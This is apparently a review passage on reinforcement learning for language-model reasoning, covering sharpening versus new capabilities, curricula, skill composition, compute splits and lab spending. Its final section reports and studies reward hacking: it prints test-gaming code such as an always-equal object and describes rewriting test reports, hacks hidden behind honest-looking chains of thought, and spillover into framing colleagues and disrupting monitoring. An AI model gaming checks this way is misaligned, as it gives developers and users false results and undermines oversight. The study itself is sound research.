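In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the changes in a model's text that improve its answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, and its accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then changed how the base model generated its answers and measured how much of that gain each change recovered.

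If RL only makes likely solutions more likely, sharpening the base model's distribution should have a similar effect. The team used power sampling, which draws each complete answer in proportion to the fourth power of its probability. An answer twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. On the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, but always choosing the base model's most probable token scored 13.3%. Sharpening therefore recovered none of RL's gain on AIME and about 18% of it on the easier MATH-500.

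This doesn't rule out sharpening under all conditions. Answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, and power sampling raised the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion from 12% to 22%.

Next, the team combined the two models. At every step, the program compared the two models' most probable next tokens, given the text so far. If the tokens matched, the program sampled the next token from the base model as usual. If they differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, it inserted the RL model's most probable token.

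| How the answer was generated | Accuracy | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 17% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| Hybrid, with the RL model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 100% |

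The hybrid recovered nearly all of the gain, although the base model sampled 96% of its tokens. The few tokens from the RL model changed much of what followed, because the base model continued from them. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the RL model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's.

The RL model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to start with just "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. That figure is rough, because adding the next word, "I", halved the benefit, and separate runs of the unchanged base model varied between about 8.2% and 10.3%. The later tokens clearly mattered more, adding 5.2 points beyond the same opening.

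Zhang and colleagues give an example from AIME 2025. The problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. Once these were added to get 118, the base model's most probable continuation was to start a new section, but the RL model chose "Wait". Continuing from there, the base model checked whether the families overlapped. They share the pair (0, 0), so the correct answer is 117. The base model alone gave that answer in none of 16 attempts, the hybrid in 10, and the RL model in 15.

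When a fixed rule inserted "Wait" wherever the base model started a section right after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5%, presumably because the rule often interrupted sound reasoning. In the hybrid's successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, openings and pauses such as "Wait" made up about 2% of the borrowed changes, and about three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. RL had taught the model when to stop and check, along with many less visible preferences.

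The team then gave each method many more attempts.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The RL model had lost its lead over the base model by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The hybrid solved more problems than either model. Its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its 5.9-point lead over the base model could be due to chance. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer gave only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining them within an answer.

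The hybrid kept more of the base model's variety than the RL model did. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model had 15.6 different openings on average, the RL model 3.2 and the hybrid 9.7. This suggests that a model can make RL's useful choices without losing as much variety. However, the hybrid takes more compute because it runs both models for every token. The scores count only final answers, so lucky guesses may inflate all three at 256 attempts.

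Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown that RL creates solutions unavailable to the base model. But the base model might almost never complete a solution even if it would write nearly all of the text in it. Suppose a solution depends on 30 choices and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It would get all 30 right about once in a billion attempts. If RL raises each choice to 98%, the chance of a complete solution is about 55%. The base model's chances are better than this on most real problems, as its pass@256 shows. Still, many small changes in probability can together produce a solution that is new in practice.

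### Reaching problems that the base model never solves

A model cannot improve those 30 choices by practicing only on that problem, because every rollout would fail. It has to learn them elsewhere, such as on easier problems that need fewer of them. A reward that gives partial credit can also help. When Clay and colleagues scored their models by how close the output came to the target movie quote, RL could teach the quote even to models that had almost no chance of producing it at the start.

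Longer training on a wider range of problems may have a similar effect. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged RL can uncover strategies that base models do not find "even under extensive sampling". The conflict with Yue and colleagues may arise because many earlier runs used a single subject and stopped too soon. However, Wen and colleagues note that Liu, Diao and colleagues also saw losses in pass@$k$.

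More training steps are not enough by themselves. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), simply extending one run caused a sudden drop in programming scores. The researchers restored progress by resetting the optimizer and making the current model the new reference for the KL penalty. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that gains from prolonged training still shrank after thousands of steps, so the company began sampling more rollouts per problem.

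A developer can also choose the problems to suit the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds with each of five models. In each round, they sampled 256 attempts per training problem to find those the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve, then ran GRPO on problems that included both hard and solvable ones.

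On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable. After training, 350 problems were unsolved, so the models must also have lost 38 that they could solve before.

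This is evidence that training can move the boundary, but not that RL can do so alone, because each round began with imitation of a stronger model. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models is the distilled model that Wen and colleagues relied on to judge competition mathematics, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on the first attempt. Something in the test, perhaps the length limit or the answer format, probably lowered its score, and part of the gain may come from learning to deal with it.

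### Can RL combine old skills into new ones?

Artificial tasks make it easier to tell what a model knew before RL. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used functions that transform strings of letters. One function might reverse a string, and another might move every letter one place along the alphabet. Applying both in turn changes "cat" to "tac" and then to "ubd". Yuan and colleagues argue that a model that already knows the individual functions can learn to combine them through RL, and that this counts as a new skill.

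Direct RL fails when the combinations are too long. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct RL on chains of four such functions stayed below 3% accuracy, even after 80 million training tokens. SFT on combined functions brought the model to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%, using half as many tokens in total. With a smaller set of functions, the model scored about 48% after SFT and 61% after RL. Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise had to provide the strategies through SFT before RL could improve them.

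In other cases, models trained with RL generalized to arrangements of steps that were not in their training problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After RL, the model could handle more numbers than in training and build tree shapes it had not practiced. It learned shallow, balanced trees such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before deep, lopsided ones, and it remained weak on trees with most of the calculation in the right-hand branch.

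The most direct test also controls the pre-training. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model first learned simple rules for rewriting symbols from data the researchers designed. RL then rewarded only correct final answers. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts helped early on, but the gains leveled off. Researchers cannot run the same check on ordinary mathematics because, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out, they usually cannot list every valid intermediate step.

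Training on separate skills often doesn't teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models good at individual mathematical skills, often with accuracy above 69%, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two skills together, which the training set had deliberately excluded. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on separate skills did not reliably produce the combination, although training on combined tasks improved the separate skills. This difference between the two kinds of training explains much of the apparent conflict with Yuan and colleagues, whose claim is about learning to combine skills.

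Success also depends on the kind of combination required. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects, a task they had almost never managed before RL, and could then combine two kinds of simulation in one program. The paper attributes this ability to the structure of code, where working pieces can often be joined together. A mathematical problem may instead require a new idea about how two methods fit together.

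In both *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe*, scores mostly stayed near zero after RL on problems that called for a different kind of solution. In these experiments, RL was much better at building new solutions from steps the model could already perform than at finding a new kind of step. Both results date from 2025, and larger models or longer training may do better.

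## Why does RL come third, and how much computing does it get?

RL trains a model on its own attempts, so some of those attempts have to succeed. Pre-training and SFT come first because they make the model capable enough to succeed sometimes. A longer pre-training run makes RL more productive but leaves less of the computing budget for it, so the developer has to decide how to divide the budget among the stages.

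### Habits that make RL work better

Two models can start RL with similar scores and finish with very different ones. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B the same RL training on Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target. Both models did poorly at first, but by the end Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

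The team looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking a result, going back after a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backward from the target. Qwen's text showed these habits before RL, and Llama's rarely did. The team then primed Llama by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions full of these habits. After that, the same RL brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Solutions with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the habits. Filler text of the same length did not help.

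RL can strengthen a habit only if the habit appears in the rollouts. Each update of R1-Zero used a batch of 512 rollouts. If a model backtracks after a failed approach once in 10,000 rollouts, only about 5% of batches that size contain an example. If priming raises the rate to 20%, a batch contains about 100 examples, enough for RL to strengthen the habit if it helps.

The habits can also come from pre-training. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pre-training on web pages about mathematics that had been selected and rewritten to show the habits. RL then improved the model about as much as it had improved Qwen. In related work described in AMD's *Pretraining Just Got Smarter* (2025), the company Essential AI found self-reflection in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 198 billion tokens of pre-training, a small fraction of the trillions that developers now use.

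The Countdown models were small, and working backward from a target suits that game unusually well. Other tasks may call for other habits.

### Cold starts and partial solutions

If the reward stays at zero, the scoring may be at fault. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends first checking the answer-extraction program and the format reward. If both work, Verma advises getting SFT right and then giving partial credit to attempts that come close.

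The SFT part of this advice is called a cold start. A few thousand worked examples can teach a model the answer format and some basic methods, which raises its success rate on many problems. The model may still produce no successful rollouts on the hardest problems.

For those problems, a trainer can give the model the start of a worked solution and let it finish. STaR's hints instead contained the final answer. In the earlier example, a solution depends on 30 choices, each of which the model gets right half the time.

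| Choices supplied in the hint | Chance of getting the rest right | Chance of a success in 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion | practically zero |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 25 | 3.1% | 40% |
| 28 | 25% | 99% |

When the hint supplies the first 28 choices, nearly every group of attempts includes a success to reinforce. As the model gets better at the last two choices, the trainer shortens the hint until the model is practicing the whole problem. This method requires a worked solution for every problem. The model also practices from openings that someone else wrote, which may look nothing like its own.

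Some tasks are still too hard for a model to learn through RL. Verma used RL to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in whole software repositories. The training became stable, but the model did not learn the task. Verma then turned to on-policy distillation from a stronger model.

### How much can one score teach?

Even when some rollouts succeed, each verdict carries little information. If a model passes with probability $p$, a right-or-wrong verdict provides on average

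$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time, 0.08 when it passes 1% of the time, and 0.01 when it passes 0.1% of the time.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) contrasts RL with SFT, where the information grows with the number of tokens. If each rollout supplies at most one bit, the 5.3 million rollouts of the R1-Zero run supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. DeepSeek had pre-trained the same model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

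If RL provides little information, a few added parameters should be enough to hold it. One test of this idea used LoRA, which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Small LoRA add-ons did worse than full training in SFT on large datasets, but in RL on math problems, even the smallest possible add-on did as well as full training. For Llama 3.1 8B, that add-on has about 3 million parameters, or less than 0.04% of the model.

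The low information content also makes RL an inefficient way to learn facts. Generating a 10,000-token rollout and training on it takes about a third more arithmetic than training alone, and the verdict adds at most one bit. Pre-training on 10,000 tokens of text provides 10,000 targets. It therefore makes sense for the model to learn as much as possible from text first and to use RL for what is hard to learn from text, such as which of its own approaches tend to work. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pre-training gives the model knowledge, while SFT and RL let it access that knowledge.

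### A complete training pipeline for chess

None of this shows how long pre-training should last before RL begins. Testing many combinations of pre-training and RL on large language models would cost too much, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, through all three stages.

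The pre-training data was 54 billion tokens of human chess games from the website Lichess. The vocabulary had only 81 tokens, and each move was written as four of them: the piece, where it started, where it went, and whether anything special happened, such as check or castling.

For SFT, the team used 33,000 chess puzzles. A pre-trained model generated several possible continuations for each puzzle. The team merged continuations that began with the same moves into a tree, wrote the tree out branch by branch and put the correct solution at the end. The resulting chain of thought consists entirely of chess moves.

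RL used GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The team ran RL for 1,000 to 5,000 updates on models of four sizes, starting from different points in pre-training, for 36 combinations in all. They measured the computing used in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations.

RL raised pass@1 in every run. But at small compute budgets, the best runs used nearly all their compute for pre-training, because extra RL could not make up for weak pre-training. As the budget grew, RL's share in the best runs increased, rising from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters.

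### A scaling law for two stages

Shen and colleagues summarized these runs in a formula for pass@1 after RL:

$$R = f\big(L(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pre-training tokens, and $L$ is the model's loss on human games it had not seen. $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the computing spent on RL, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount, $10^{20}$ FLOPs. The function $f$ gives the score at the reference amount, and $g$ gives the gain from ten times as much RL computing.

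Pre-training affects both terms. Models with a lower loss tended to score higher after RL, and the ranking by loss matched the ranking by score more closely with more RL (the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99). The gain $g$ rose mainly with the number of pre-training tokens and slightly with model size.

Suppose one model scores 40% with the reference amount of RL compute and gains 5 points from each tenfold increase, while a model with better pre-training scores 50% and gains 8. With a tenth of the reference amount, they score 35% and 42%. The better model's lead grows from 7 points to 10 as compute rises to the reference amount, so more RL widens the gap that pre-training created.

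The formula also suggests why larger budgets favor RL. For a fixed model size, the team modeled pre-training loss with the Chinchilla law, named after a DeepMind model:

$$L(N,T) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}}$$

An extra unit of pre-training lowers this loss by an amount proportional to $1/T^{1+\beta}$. An extra unit of RL raises the score by an amount proportional to $1/C_{\text{RL}}$. Both gains shrink as compute grows, but the gain from pre-training shrinks faster. If $f$ is close to a straight line and $g$ changes slowly, RL's share of the best split therefore grows with total compute.

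Shen and colleagues used the fitted formula to search for the best split at 260 budgets. At the budget where each model size first became the best choice, RL's share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These shares are predictions, but the formula's predicted scores for the best splits closely matched those of the real runs.

The case for RL is weaker if the aim is to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, which pass@16 measures. RL raised pass@16 for the 20-million-parameter model, mostly early in training. For larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, and extra pre-training often raised it more than the same amount of RL did.

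### Which moves did RL promote?

Chess lets researchers see what lies behind the flat pass@16, because they can list every legal move in a position and calculate the probability that the model gives to each. Shen and colleagues did this before and after RL, averaging over 128 sampled chains of thought per puzzle. They looked for three kinds of change:

- The correct move was already among the model's top three, and RL made it more likely.
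- The correct move had a probability below 5%, and RL brought it into the top three.
- The correct move stayed outside the top three, and RL strengthened the wrong move that the model already preferred.

The first kind was the most common on easy puzzles, while the other two became more frequent on harder ones. RL made the model more likely to play correct moves that it had almost never chosen and, in other positions, wrong moves that it already favored.

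These two effects can nearly cancel in pass@16 while pass@1 rises. Suppose a model finds the right move 4% of the time on each of two puzzles. RL raises this to 40% on the first and lowers it to 0.4% on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 4% to about 20%, but average pass@16 rises only from 48% to 53%.

This result is relevant to the dispute over whether RL only sharpens what a model already prefers. Shen and colleagues tested whether raising all the model's move probabilities from before RL to a single power could reproduce its probabilities after RL. The fit was moderate, and the best power varied widely between positions. Sharpening therefore describes the change on average but misses much of the change in individual positions. Raising a move from under 5% probability to the top three is also a smaller step than finding a solution the model would need millions of attempts to produce.

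After RL, the models' chains of thought also contained better candidate moves for both sides and more alternatives at each point, but they did not extend any further ahead. The models still had trouble with continuations longer than five moves.

### Does the chess result carry over to mathematics?

Shen and colleagues ran a smaller test with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They pre-trained it on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them mathematical text, and saved 14 versions along the way, the earliest after 10 billion tokens. Each version then went through SFT on worked solutions and RL on about 25,000 math problems. Versions with lower pre-training loss again scored higher after RL, and those pre-trained on more tokens improved faster.

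This supports the link between pre-training and RL, but it does not show the best split for a language model, because the team tested only one model size and did not compare budgets. The chess shares are not a reliable guide for language models either, because every puzzle has a single correct solution that a program can check exactly, and chess requires no knowledge of the world. A language model has far more to learn from pre-training, and its RL has to cover many kinds of task.

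### RL's returns level off

The straight line in the chess formula cannot continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to RL runs:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the score before RL, $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing that brings half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. For a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and $B = 1$, the curve gives:

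| Computing, relative to $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.6% |
| 1 | 40.0% |
| 10 | 56.4% |
| 100 | 59.6% |

The two tenfold increases in computing in the middle of the curve add about 16 points each, so a run's scores in that range form a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computing. The next tenfold increase adds about 3 points. The steady gains that Microsoft AI reported over thousands of updates may come from the middle of such a curve.

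Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour) on these experiments. They found that many choices of algorithm, such as how to normalize advantages, mostly change how fast a model approaches its performance ceiling. Some training recipes have higher ceilings than others, so a method that is ahead early in a run may fall behind later. For stable recipes, the early part of the curve predicted the rest well, including in one run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

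Estimating the limit of what RL can achieve requires training until improvement starts to slow. Among the chess models, Shen and colleagues trained only those with 20 million parameters long enough to do this. Versions with lower pre-training loss had a higher limit, so at least at this small size, better pre-training raised the level RL could reach as well as the speed of improvement.

### What developers spend

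In mid-2025, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, still described spending on RL as generally small next to pre-training. By January 2026, the firm's follow-up, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), reported that the labs were concentrating on scaling up RL while still improving pre-training. In December 2026, Lambert compared RL with pre-training for three models.

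| Model | Pre-training, GPU-hours | RL, GPU-hours | RL relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

DeepSeek reports training R1-Zero with RL for 198 hours on 512 GPUs. That comes to about 0.10 million GPU-hours, most of Lambert's figure for RL, which is consistent with the first row. The RL run for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection, used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts, roughly 19 times as many as R1-Zero's run.

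The high ratios for Beam and Inkling have different causes. Beam's RL took about 50 times as many GPU-hours as R1's, while its pre-training took at most about one and a half times as many. Inkling's RL took only three times as many as R1's, but its pre-training took about 24 times fewer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's gains partly to "more efficient pre-training" as well as to "a large, unified RL run". Cheaper pre-training raises RL's share even if the RL run stays the same. (An hour on a 2026 GPU also does more work than an hour on DeepSeek's older ones.)

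Inkling's ratio is also the least certain. Thinking Machines Lab reports how long pre-training took but not how many GPUs it used, so Lambert assumed about 1,500. If the true number was 3,000, the ratio would be about 2.

### Why GPU-hours overstate RL's share

GPU-hours measure how long the hardware is in use, while the chess shares measure how much arithmetic it does. Lambert cautions that RL's share of FLOPs is smaller than its share of GPU-hours, because RL spends much of its time sampling.

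During pre-training, a GPU can process thousands of tokens at once because the whole text is already available. When sampling, it has to generate each rollout one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPU reads the model's parameters from memory and then does relatively little arithmetic with them. Generating many rollouts in parallel helps, but long rollouts use more memory, so fewer fit at once. Some GPUs may also sit idle while the slowest rollouts finish.

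If GPUs reach 40% of their maximum speed in pre-training and average 20% in RL, Beam's ratio of 1.7 in GPU-hours would be about 0.85 in arithmetic, so RL would have used less arithmetic than pre-training. The real rates depend on the system, and a precise conversion would need measurements from the company.

Rollouts have also become much slower. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites Microsoft AI's measurements of a million rollouts from one day of training. The median rollout took 2 minutes for following instructions, 7 for mathematics and science, and 93 for software engineering, where a typical rollout involved 249 turns of using tools and reading the results. Many tasks also need a second language model to grade the attempts, which takes more computing. Monitoring the model's reasoning for misbehavior also adds to the total, and OpenAI estimated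 that it takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

Lambert also reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. In it, pre-training falls from 67% of their computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, including RL, rises from 5% to 55%. The later figures are projections, and the total includes running models for users. Pre-training's share can also fall without any drop in the amount of computing it uses. If the companies' total computing grew tenfold over the period, 7% of the new total would be slightly more than 67% of the old one.

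These shares for RL are far above the chess optimum of 28%, even allowing for the difference in units. The companies aren't necessarily overspending on RL, because they can use the same base model for many RL runs and experiments, while the chess budgets covered one pre-training run and one RL run.

### Is pre-training still improving?

In November 2026, OpenAI published unusually direct evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well the company's base models predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other methods are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

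The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fits two straight lines to them. The average loss per token fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

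The models' capabilities improved rapidly while pre-training was improving slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

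The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. The test text is small and comes only from OpenAI's own material, so adding more code to the pre-training data could lower the loss without making the model better at everything. OpenAI's models have also used different tokenizers, and a tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, which affects comparisons between older and newer models. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

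If the chess result holds for large language models, better base models should also gain more from RL. This cannot be tested with OpenAI's data, which describe the models before post-training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates how much progress comes from sources other than better base models. It compares open reasoning models by their base model's perplexity and their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At the same perplexity, newer models still improved about 52% as fast as the best open models did overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). This improvement includes gains from giving models more time to reason as well as from RL, and Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

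## What does rewarding only the outcome leave unsupervised?

More RL makes a model better at whatever the verifier checks, which is usually a final answer or the results of a few tests. Such a verifier doesn't check what the model writes in its chain of thought or how it passes the tests. Many tasks have no verifier.

### Reasoning text that nobody grades

R1-Zero's chains of thought mixed English and Chinese, an early sign that a chain of thought can help a model reach the right answer and still be hard to read. Tang and colleagues likewise found that unmodified RL without demonstrations tends to produce reasoning with little visible structure.

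A chain of thought can also read well and misdescribe how the model reached its answer. This is hard to test in ordinary language, because two readers may disagree about what a paragraph claims. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore used text that a program can check line by line. They trained models with half a billion parameters, from scratch, to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each path, the training text recorded the work of A*, a standard search algorithm, which always explores the available cell with the lowest value of

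$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$, and $h(n)$ is the distance from $n$ to the goal if there were no walls. Whenever A* adds a cell to its list or finishes with one, it prints a line such as `create 3 4 c5 c7`, which gives the cell's coordinates followed by $g(n)$ and $h(n)$.

Some models were trained on correct search records. Others were trained on records that paired each maze and its correct path with the search from a different maze. The second group solved mazes about as well as the first, and did better on mazes of an unfamiliar kind. Training with GRPO then raised the share of correct paths but didn't make the models' search records more valid, and sometimes made them less valid.

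Intermediate text can help a model even when its apparent meaning has nothing to do with the problem. Lee and colleagues found similar evidence in addition networks that learned from scratchpads full of random digits. But these are small networks with a vocabulary made for one puzzle. A large model has trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary language before RL begins, which probably keeps its reasoning closer to the usual meanings of words. The model also has to use the text to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next, though perhaps not in a form that people can read.

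*Position* (2025) argues against describing these tokens as thoughts or treating their number as a measure of effort. In the maze experiments, the number of tokens had little to do with how much computation the maze required.

Large models can also leave important things out of their text. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during RL. Anthropic found signs that the model was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

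Developers can reward readability, as DeepSeek did with its language reward, which slightly lowered programming scores. Tang and colleagues measure readability separately from accuracy. They have a language model compare two chains of thought for the same problem and choose the clearer one. They also fine-tune a weaker model on the reasoning and see how much it improves. Neither test compares the text with the computation behind it, and a clear but false account could do well on the first. If a developer used the first test as a reward, training would favor whatever text the judging model chose, whether or not it was accurate.

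### Passing the tests without doing the task

Suppose a model has to write a function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and the verifier runs three tests:

```python
assert is_leap(2000) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2024) == True
```

This program passes all three:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

It has memorized the tests, and it gives the wrong answer for 2028. The next program does not contain even the two correct years:

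```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def is_leap(year):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

It returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeds, including the one with `False`. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking because it earns the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

If a group of 16 rollouts contains three honest solutions and one of these programs, GRPO gives all four the same advantage, +1.73. On a hard problem where honest attempts pass 5% of the time and the hack always passes, hacking earns 20 times as much reward on average. More tests would catch the first program, which fails on any leap year missing from its list, but not the second, which passes however many comparisons the developer adds.

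The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how such behavior spreads. Let $L$ be the log-odds of a behavior, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of rollouts that show it. If its rewards are on average $g$ standard deviations above those of the alternatives in the same group, then per batch

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \kappa\eta\, g$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. If the right side equals 0.02, a hack that starts in 1% of rollouts reaches 50% after about 230 batches and 99% after another 230. If $g$ is negative, the hack dies out.

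Beam's developer, Reflection, fitted the constant on a single run. With measurements from the model before RL, the equation then predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A related equation's predictions of reward gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Developers can use this method to find a bad reward function before paying for the run. They cannot use it to predict a hack that never appears in the first samples, because they could not measure the hack's frequency or reward.

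### Does cheating spread to other behavior?

In 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tests also made its models behave badly elsewhere, which would be a more serious problem than the cheating itself. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce that result at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters.

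The researchers trained the models on hard programming problems and left three hacks open. A model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program with a success code before any test ran, or change the test report to "passed". In one version, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most settings. In another, the prompt didn't mention the hacks, but the team had first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described them. Both Olmo models then learned to hack during RL, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

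The team gave the Olmo models from the second version a set of tests unrelated to programming puzzles. Two of the tests checked whether the model would frame a colleague and whether it would interfere with a monitoring system.

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Overall misbehavior score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
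| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The experiment has a good control, which is the same RL with the hacks disabled. The overall score rose clearly above that control for the 32-billion-parameter model. The rise was less certain for the smaller model, because its control had also drifted toward misbehavior. Most of the increase came from a single test about framing a colleague. So cheating can spread, but it spread unevenly in these models. The result is weak evidence of how often this happens in a company's own training, where the tasks, models and safeguards all differ.

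Golechha and colleagues also found something they had not been looking for. With a stronger KL penalty, Olmo 32B more often hacked the tests while its chain of thought described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, it tended to write about the hack openly. One plausible reason is that pages of text about cheating are very unlike what the starting model would write, so the penalty on them is large, while the hack itself takes only a few lines of code. If so, a standard safeguard against drift can make the reasoning less honest. (The researchers themselves suggest that silent hacking may reflect memorization.)

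### Does RL teach models to please the grader?

A model might learn a separate trick for each environment, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a reward-seeking model then gives the same answers as one that has learned to pursue the developer's goals.

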